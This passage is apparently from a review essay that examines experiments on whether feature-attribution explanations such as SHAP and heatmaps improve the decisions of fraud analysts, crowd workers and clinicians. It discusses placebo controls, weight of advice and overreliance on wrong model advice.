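A placebo is most useful when the real explanation seems to work. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) gives a good example, though its 796 participants were crowd workers rather than experts. They saw two models' price predictions for the same Airbnb listing, each with a bar chart of feature importance, and had to say which model would be more accurate on new listings. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The new listings were all in New York, so the New York model was the right answer.

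The bars came from SHAP, from a linear regression (ridge or lasso), or from a random number generator. Dinu and colleagues also varied the data. The dense version had 19 numerical features, and the sparse version added eight more, most of them categories such as room type.

| Bars from | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
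| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so SHAP seems to add almost 20 percentage points on the sparse data, but random bars added 10. Since random bars contain no information, the participants must have found useful information elsewhere. Dinu and colleagues suggest that they looked at each model's error on the listing, which was also shown on the screen. The model with the smaller error was the right answer for six of the ten sparse listings and five of the ten dense ones, which almost exactly matches the results for random bars. The instructions had warned participants not to rely on this error.

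The remaining nine points may not all be due to SHAP. On the sparse data, the two models that SHAP explained were much further apart in accuracy (0.65 and 0.29) than the two ridge regressions (0.61 and 0.46), so the worse model may have been easier to spot. Even with the placebo, a fair comparison between methods would need them to explain the same models.

### The order of the conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues assigned purchases to the conditions at random, so one condition could get easier purchases only by chance. They did not randomise the order of the conditions. All three analysts started with the data alone, moved on to the score, and then worked through the explanations one method at a time, with TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. The effects of the displays are therefore confounded with any change in the analysts during the experiment.

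The analysts approved 72% of purchases with the data alone, 81% with the score, 82% to 85% with the real explanations and 86% with the placebos. The displays may have caused the increase, or the analysts may have become more lenient as they saw that most purchases were legitimate. Growing leniency would also explain why they caught less fraud in the later conditions.

The order also complicates the comparison between TreeSHAP and the placebos. Analysts took 11 seconds longer with TreeSHAP than with random features, but the whole difference comes from the ten-minute penalty for each escalation. They escalated 16 of the 500 purchases with TreeSHAP and six with random features. Without the penalty, they were no faster with random features, which gives little support to Amarasinghe and colleagues' suggestion that analysts had learned by the end to ignore unhelpful explanations. The confidence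 ratings are more trustworthy here. Confidence had risen through the experiment and then fell with the placebos, and a steady trend over time can't explain that reversal.

An interleaved design avoids most of these problems. Each person judges many cases, and the researchers randomise each case separately (*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, 2026). An analyst might see a purchase with TreeSHAP, then one with only the score, then one with a placebo. Tiredness and practice would affect all conditions about equally. However, what the analyst learns from one display may carry over to the next case.

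### Three analysts

Only three analysts made the 3,500 decisions in the second experiment. More purchases per condition give a better estimate of how these three respond to explanations, but little information about other analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues got the same results from regressions that allowed for differences between the analysts, so the effect on decision times did not come from one unusually slow analyst. The regressions can't show how a fourth analyst would behave. If explanations truly helped none of the three, and the three were a random sample of fraud analysts, explanations could still help up to 63% of the profession (a one-sided 95% limit).

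The researchers could not easily have included more analysts, because these three were all that were available for this task. That makes the result quite relevant to the retailer. For a bank with 200 analysts and a different model, it is only a reason to run a test.

In interviews afterwards, the three analysts described using the same display in different ways. One stopped using the explanations when they didn't make sense, and became faster. Another read them carefully, checked them against the data, and expected to get faster after learning to trust them. The analysts also pointed out that they get regular feedback on their mistakes in their real work. The experiment gave them none, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth following.

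### Larger groups with less expertise

Larger studies have mostly had to recruit non-professionals. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested 159 people with basic knowledge of machine learning, most of them students. As in fraud review, participants saw cases that a random forest had flagged and judged whether the flag was correct. They always saw the model's confidence score, so the comparison isolates the effect of SHAP.

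In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates each saw ten people whom the model had flagged as earning over $50,000 and judged whether they really did, first without SHAP and then with it. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, and it ruled out a difference of five points or more in either direction. This is stronger evidence that SHAP made little difference than a non-significant result alone, and the fraud experiments included no comparable test.

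Showing each case twice keeps its difficulty constant, but people may stick to their first answer, which would hide some of SHAP's effect. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) still recommends a similar sequence, in which people guess on their own, can then see the prediction, and finally decide with the explanation. This sequence isolates the explanation's effect well, but most people wouldn't use the software this way.

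The second experiment, with 57 people, avoided repeating cases. Participants judged predictions of whether school pupils would pass mathematics, with SHAP values for one set of pupils and without them for another. Accuracy again did not differ significantly, but the result is compatible with SHAP either halving the odds of a correct answer or more than doubling them.

SHAP did affect what participants paid attention to. For one pupil, only 2 of 20 people without SHAP mentioned the number of absences in their reasoning, compared with 11 of 29 who saw its large SHAP value. In the first experiment, groups of students reported in writing that they relied mainly on the feature values, followed by the confidence score. When the SHAP values seemed odd, they typically adjusted the confidence score in their heads. The score therefore remained the main thing they took from the model. This worries Weerts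 and colleagues because such scores are often badly calibrated, so predictions with a score of 80% may not be correct 80% of the time.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from a real fraud dataset and four public datasets about health, credit and income. The models were logistic regressions and boosted tree ensembles. Each participant saw a randomised mix of eight versions of SHAP and a control without explanations. The SHAP versions differed in how they filled in features treated as unknown.

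None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy. The best of them raised the estimated odds of a correct decision by 19%, with a 95% interval from about 19% lower to 74% higher, so a useful effect is still possible. The choice of version mattered more for how clear people found the charts and how confident they felt. They found the charts clearest when SHAP filled in each unknown feature independently of the others, and more confusing when it replaced unknown features with zeros. Three versions clearly raised their confidence. One of these, which filled in only values that fit the known ones, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%.

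Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. The worry is reasonable, but extra confidence is harmful only if it changes what people do, for example by keeping an analyst from taking a second look at a wrong decision. To detect overreliance, researchers need to compare how often people follow the model when it is wrong, with and without the explanation.

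## Clinicians' decisions with and without attributions

Medical researchers usually test for overreliance with vignettes, which are short descriptions of real or invented patients. A doctor reads the case and chooses a diagnosis or a dose. In some experiments, the doctor then sees a model's advice and can change the answer. In others, researchers compare decisions made with and without advice. The answers don't affect any patient's treatment, so researchers can include wrong advice without harming anyone.

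When the answer is a number, the weight of advice measures how far the advice moved it:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood for an operation, a model recommends 6, and the surgeon settles on 5. The surgeon has moved 3 of the 4 units towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A value of 0 means the surgeon kept the first answer, and 1 means the surgeon adopted the advice. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that the value can also be negative, if someone moves away from the advice, or above 1, if someone overshoots it. The measure ignores the size of the gap between the first answer and the advice, so a surgeon who goes from 5 units to the recommended 6 scores 1 for changing the order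 by one unit.

Moving towards advice helps only if the advice is right. A surgeon who first chooses 2 units, sees a model recommend 6 and then orders 5 has a weight of advice of 0.75, whatever the patient needs. If the patient needs 6 units, the surgeon's error shrinks from 4 units to 1. If the patient needs 2, the first answer was correct and the final order is 3 units too large. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also check whether the model's estimate was better than the person's own. They define over-reliance as following a model that is doing worse than the person, and under-reliance as ignoring one that is doing better.

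### What the explanation adds to the advice

The best-known experiment in this field doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the model's risk estimates. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a boosted tree ensemble built from the records of 53,126 procedures. Prescience estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low and explains each estimate with SHAP values. Five practising anaesthetists watched replays of recorded data and estimated the risk themselves. Each had the model's help for about half the cases and never saw the same case twice.

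| Who estimated the risk | Before surgery, for the whole operation | During surgery, for the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthetists with the model's risk and explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Model alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Each score is the probability that a case in which oxygen fell received a higher risk estimate than a case in which it did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The anaesthetists improved a lot, but none of them saw the model's risk estimate without the explanation. An anaesthetist who copied the estimate and ignored the bars would have scored 0.83 before surgery, higher than the five anaesthetists scored with both. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues note that when the anaesthetists departed from the model's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. If the bars helped them notice the model's mistakes, the effect was too small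 to make up for the accurate estimates they rejected.

The paper also estimates that with Prescience, anaesthetists could anticipate 30% of low-oxygen episodes instead of the current 15%, or about 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States. This is a large extrapolation from five people, and anaesthetists can't always prevent the episodes they anticipate.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) included the missing comparison in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system rather than a deep network, trained on the records of 17,083 patients. Each doctor judged 16 cases, some with no advice and the others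 with one of three kinds of added information. The table shows how far the doses differed from those doctors chose for the same patients without advice.

| Doctors also saw | Difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| The AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| The AI's doses and feature importance | 85 | 0.05 |

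The AI's advice changed what the doctors prescribed, and adding feature importance made no meaningful difference to the size of that change. The doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition, so the explanation didn't noticeably slow them down, perhaps because some of them hardly looked at it.

The 90 ml overstates the effect of the advice, because the measure counts a difference in either direction as positive, so even two groups of doctors who saw no advice would differ somewhat. The 70 ml difference with other doctors' doses was nowhere near statistically significant, which gives some idea of how much prescriptions vary anyway. The experiment also can't show whether any of the changes were improvements, because doctors don't agree on the right doses for sepsis.

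Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and several commented that the features the AI listed made little physiological sense. Their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice that came with explanations. Most ratings were low, which makes a correlation harder to detect, but the result is still a good reason to observe clinicians' decisions rather than rely on their stated preferences.

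SHAP seemed to have more influence in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025). The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. For each vignette, they made a decision, saw a system's recommendation, and decided again. Each participant judged six vignettes with each of three displays. The order of the displays varied so that practice wouldn't favour one of them.

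| Clinicians saw | Weight of advice | Trust score | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0.50 | 25.7 | 60.3 |
| Result and SHAP | 0.61 | 28.9 | 68.5 |
| Result, SHAP and clinical text | 0.73 | 31.0 | 72.7 |

The clinicians moved halfway to the advice when they saw only the result, and almost three-quarters of the way when they also saw the SHAP chart and a written clinical explanation. The researchers conclude that a clinical explanation increases acceptance more than SHAP does. But every clinician who read the explanation also saw the chart, so the experiment didn't test the explanation alone. It might have worked just as well without the chart, in which case a hospital could leave the chart out. Or it might have worked by explaining the chart, which many clinicians find hard to read.

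The effect also varied between departments. Among emergency clinicians, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.69 with SHAP and 0.83 with the text. In surgical departments, the corresponding values were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, and the differences were not significant. These groups are small, so the contrast may be due to chance, but surgeons may also have firmer views about how much blood their own operations need.

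The clinicians accepted more advice when it came with more explanation, but a hospital would want this only if the advice was better than the clinicians' first answers. A persuasive text attached to a bad recommendation might raise the weight of advice just as much. It is therefore premature to read the table as a ranking of displays from worst to best, or to present the findings as a guide to best practice, as the paper does.

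A placebo explanation can show whether clinicians respond to an explanation's content or just to having one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test with ten cases. Clinicians first chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw a deep network's dose, and finally saw that dose with an explanation. The researchers had shuffled the features and their contributions in the explanation without telling the clinicians.

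Other kinds of information can be at least as persuasive as feature attributions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received a model's predictions with feature contributions, example cases, or information about the model's performance. They agreed with 63% of the predictions when they saw feature contributions, about 69% when they saw performance information, and 76% when they saw examples. All three rates were well above the 42% agreement with a standard clinical score, but agreement is useful only insofar as the predictions are right.

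### When the advice is wrong

To test whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice, researchers have to include wrong recommendations. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician judged five cases without advice and 12 with it. A third of the recommendations were wrong. One was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs.

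The researchers wrote the recommendations and explanations themselves, so there was no trained model for the explanations to be faithful to. The feature-based explanations listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. Others gave experts' rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. A placebo explanation consisted only of a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes.

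Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Without advice, the clinicians' average score was 0.357.

| Explanation | Average score with correct advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

With correct advice, clinicians averaged 0.384 across the four explanation types, which was not significantly better than with no advice. They would have scored 1 if they had always followed it. Wrong advice lowered their average to 0.299, about a sixth below the average with no advice. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so clinicians did no better overall with a system that was right two-thirds of the time than with no system.

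Clinicians scored lowest when they received wrong advice with a feature-based explanation, and this was the only one of the four scores significantly below the score without advice. That comparison combines the effect of the wrong advice with the effect of the explanation, so it doesn't show that such explanations make bad advice more harmful, though people often cite it as evidence that they do. Wrong advice without an explanation scored 0.298, only 0.036 higher than wrong advice with a feature-based one. If the two averages were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the explanation's effect would run from a loss of about 0.10 to a gain of about 0.03. Feature-based explanations may have made things worse, but the clearer result is that they didn't protect clinicians from the wrong advice.

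These explanations may have given the clinicians no clue that anything was wrong, because a list of true facts about the patient looks sensible beside almost any drug. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a fairer test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's errors, using models whose heatmaps showed their faults.

In a study reported by The Hospitalist, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states were randomly assigned to see AI predictions with explanations (226 clinicians) or without them (231). Each clinician judged how likely nine patients with acute respiratory failure were to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and the explanations were heatmaps on the X-rays. Some predictions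 came from a standard model and others from a model with a systematic bias.

Without AI, the clinicians made the correct diagnosis about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Healthcare Dive gives the changes from that baseline:

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
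| Biased | −11.3 points | about −9.0 points |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model, which was not statistically significant. They added 1.5 points to the benefit of the standard model.

According to the University of Michigan account, the heatmaps for the biased models explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood such a heatmap had good reason to discard the prediction. But a red patch over a bone is hard to interpret. The clinician has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that low bone density is a sign of age, and that the model has therefore probably based its prediction of pneumonia or heart failure on the patient's age instead of the lungs. Jabbour similarly said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

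The experiment is strong evidence that hospitals shouldn't rely on heatmaps to protect staff from a biased model. It is weaker evidence about SHAP charts, where clinicians could see the problem in a long bar labelled "age". They would still have to decide whether the model weighted age too heavily, which is hard to judge when age affects the risk of disease.

### Heatmaps compared with written reasons

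*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared heatmaps, which users must interpret, with explanations that a language model wrote in plain sentences. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under another title. In one experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in a photograph, a much harder task with hundreds of possible answers. The AI predictions came from deep networks.

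Participants saw the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or text written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Only the heatmap is a feature attribution. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, after participants saw the AI's output.

| Display | Laypeople, AI right | Laypeople, AI wrong | Physicians, all cases |
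|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Language model's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

The Grad-CAM heatmap had little measured effect on laypeople. It added 0.9 points to the gain from correct predictions and 0.7 points to the loss from wrong ones. The experiment may have missed a larger effect, since the 95% interval for the change in loss runs from about 4 points less to 6 points more. But there is no sign that the heatmap helped people tell good predictions from bad ones.

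The language model's text had a much clearer effect. It made laypeople follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. Wrong predictions hurt their performance more with the text than with the prediction alone, and the difference was statistically significant. In one example, the network mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the mistake by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, so a layperson had no obvious reason to doubt the explanation.

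Laypeople still did best overall with the text, but only because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. They did 4.8 points better with the text than with the prediction alone when the AI was right, and 6.5 points worse when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same size, the text would help more than it hurt only with a model that was right more than about 58% of the time. The average improvement in such an experiment therefore depends on how many AI errors the researchers included.

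On average, physicians showed the opposite pattern, improving most with the prediction alone and least with the text, but none of the differences between displays was significant. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best when they saw no explanation, which matches the averages. Physicians improved 8.1 points less with the text than with the prediction alone, but the 95% interval runs from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more. The 4.2-point shortfall for Grad-CAM is even less certain. The safest conclusion is that physicians gained a lot from the predictions, with no evidence that heatmaps helped them further.

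Heatmaps may have made the physicians slightly more confident. Their confidence rose significantly with Grad-CAM and with the text, but not with the prediction alone. However, the increases again did not differ significantly from each other.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians were resilient to wrong advice, because wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy with any display. But their accuracy could not have fallen much, since their first choice of diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI. A physician who would have named the wrong disease anyway, but switches to the AI's wrong disease, has deferred completely without changing the accuracy score. To measure resilience, the researchers would need to look at how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

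The same problem affects their measure of deference, which counts people as deferential if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI entirely and was right 11.5% of the time would get two difficult cases wrong 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential. By this measure, 320 medical students who did the same task were significantly more deferential than the physicians. The students may have relied on the AI more, or they may have known less dermatology.

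The timing of the display may also matter. Half of the displays appeared before the participant gave a first answer, and half appeared after. Among physicians who read the language model's text, the share whom the researchers counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the text before answering. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes this as a weak point in the physicians' defences. But final accuracy was about the same in either order, once participants had a chance to reconsider. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer is easy and seems sensible, but there is little evidence that it improves their decisions.

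### Which clinicians benefit

The average effect of attributions in these experiments is close to zero, but some groups may still benefit. Non-specialists seem most likely to, because specialists often already know what an explanation would point out.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave correct advice about chest X-rays to 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. They varied whether the advice came with annotations on the image and whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. The radiologists were more accurate overall, but the other doctors benefited considerably from annotated AI advice.

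This is the best evidence that a visual explanation can improve doctors' decisions. Annotations may help because much of the difficulty in reading an X-ray is finding the abnormality, and an annotation shows a less experienced reader where to look. A heatmap on a photograph of a rash offers less, because anyone can see where the rash is. That might explain why the primary care physicians gained nothing measurable from Grad-CAM, even though they are not specialists either.

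Two features of the study make it hard to apply the result directly to attribution methods. First, the same advice appeared under both labels, so the annotations marked the finding on the image rather than what had driven a network's output. Grad-CAM heatmaps often differ from radiologists' outlines, and a coarse or misplaced heatmap would be less helpful. Second, all of the advice was correct, so anything that made doctors follow it more would have raised their accuracy, including an explanation that was merely persuasive. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* quotes Gaube and colleagues calling for research on how to help non-specialists while "minimizing blind over-reliance" when the software errs.

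Non-specialists may also benefit more from the advice than from the explanation. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, health professionals with less expertise found a decision-support tool more helpful than those with more expertise did, even when it gave no explanation (r = −0.48 between expertise and helpfulness). Adding explanations did not significantly change participants' satisfaction, trust or understanding. Explanations seemed to help when participants felt unsure what to do, but the effect fell just short of significance. These findings carry less weight than the X-ray experiment because they are based on participants' opinions rather than their decisions.

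People with the same job can also react quite differently to the same explanation. Nicolson and colleagues studied nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The model was a deep network whose estimates were explained with prototypes, which were parts of training images that resembled parts of the new one. For example, a prototype might show that a fetus looked like others at 30 weeks. Prototypes aren't feature attributions, though these came with heatmaps. Each participant judged 65 images at each of three stages.

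| Stage | Average error | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 23.5 days | 35% |
| Prediction | 15.7 days | 70% |
| Prediction and explanation | 14.3 days | 73% |

Seeing the model's prediction cut the participants' average error by a third. Adding the explanation reduced it by a further 1.4 days, but this reduction was not significant and could be partly due to practice, because everyone went through the stages in the same order. The average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71, which was also not significant. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better to follow it more. When they had the explanations, they under-relied on the model more often than they over-relied on it.

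Some participants changed much more than the averages suggest. After seeing explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with every prediction both before and after. Some participants became more accurate with explanations and others less. Nicolson and colleagues found no characteristic that predicted who would benefit, among those they tested, which included age, experience and earlier opinions of AI. With ten participants, they could have detected only a very strong predictor.

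The participants' opinions afterwards were more informative, because those who said the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones whose errors had shrunk (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and change in error). In the intensive-care study, ratings of usefulness were unrelated to how closely doctors followed the advice, but that study measured agreement with the model rather than change in error. Someone can benefit from an explanation by learning when to ignore the model, which improves accuracy without increasing agreement. The sonographers had also judged many more images before giving their opinions. The correlation comes from only ten people, so it needs repeating before anyone uses such ratings to decide which clinicians should see explanations.

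A hospital could respond to this variation by letting clinicians switch explanations on or off. This would help clinicians who can tell whether explanations are useful to them, but not those who like an explanation because it makes a wrong answer seem right. The participants' confidence rose slightly with the explanations, although their accuracy did not reliably improve.

### What vignettes leave out

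Doctors judging vignettes have no other tasks competing for their attention. The intensive-care doctors spent about 80 seconds on each case, without alarms, relatives or other patients. Under time pressure, clinicians might stop looking at explanations, or they might accept advice with less thought, which would make overreliance worse. An anaesthetist in an operating theatre also has to watch the patient while reading the chart, and the study with replayed recordings did not test this.

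Vignettes also leave out information. The physicians in the dermatology study saw a photograph but could not examine the skin, ask how long the rash had been there, or look up the patient's history, which is probably one reason their accuracy without AI was low. In a clinic, they would depend less on the AI being correct and have more grounds for rejecting its prediction when it was wrong. An explanation could therefore have less effect in practice than in the experiment, or more if the extra information helped physicians see that the explanation was wrong.

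Most of these experiments also end before participants can learn from experience. The psychiatrists judged 17 cases, and Jacobs and colleagues told them that each recommendation came from a different model, to stop them forming a view of how accurate the model was. This sensibly kept one bad recommendation from affecting the next case. But a doctor who uses the same system for a year sees how patients fare and may learn which predictions to distrust. Explanations could speed up this learning, for example if a doctor noticed that predictions with a long bar for age were often wrong. Doctors could also stop reading the explanations.

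The proportion of wrong advice is artificial too. It was zero in the X-ray experiment, about a sixth for the laypeople judging moles, and a third for the psychiatrists. Researchers need enough errors to measure overreliance, but clinicians who notice frequent errors may become more careful than with a real system that is usually right. Overreliance may be worst with a very accurate model, because long runs of correct advice give people little reason to check it.

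The researchers did not measure patient outcomes in these experiments. They scored decisions against a known diagnosis, a panel's opinion or a model's advice. This is a good substitute for outcomes in decisions such as diagnosing melanoma, where a missed case is clearly bad for the patient, but not in choosing a fluid dose for sepsis. Doctors adjust that dose as they see how the patient responds, so a different starting dose may make no difference by the next morning.

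Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, reviewed research up to March 2026 and found that SHAP had become the dominant explanation method in their field. The critical gaps they list include the lack of a standard way to evaluate explanations and the lack of evidence from prospective trials. A prospective trial of a system like Prescience would randomly assign operations to usual monitoring, the risk estimate alone, or the risk estimate with its explanation, and count how often patients' oxygen fell too low in each group.
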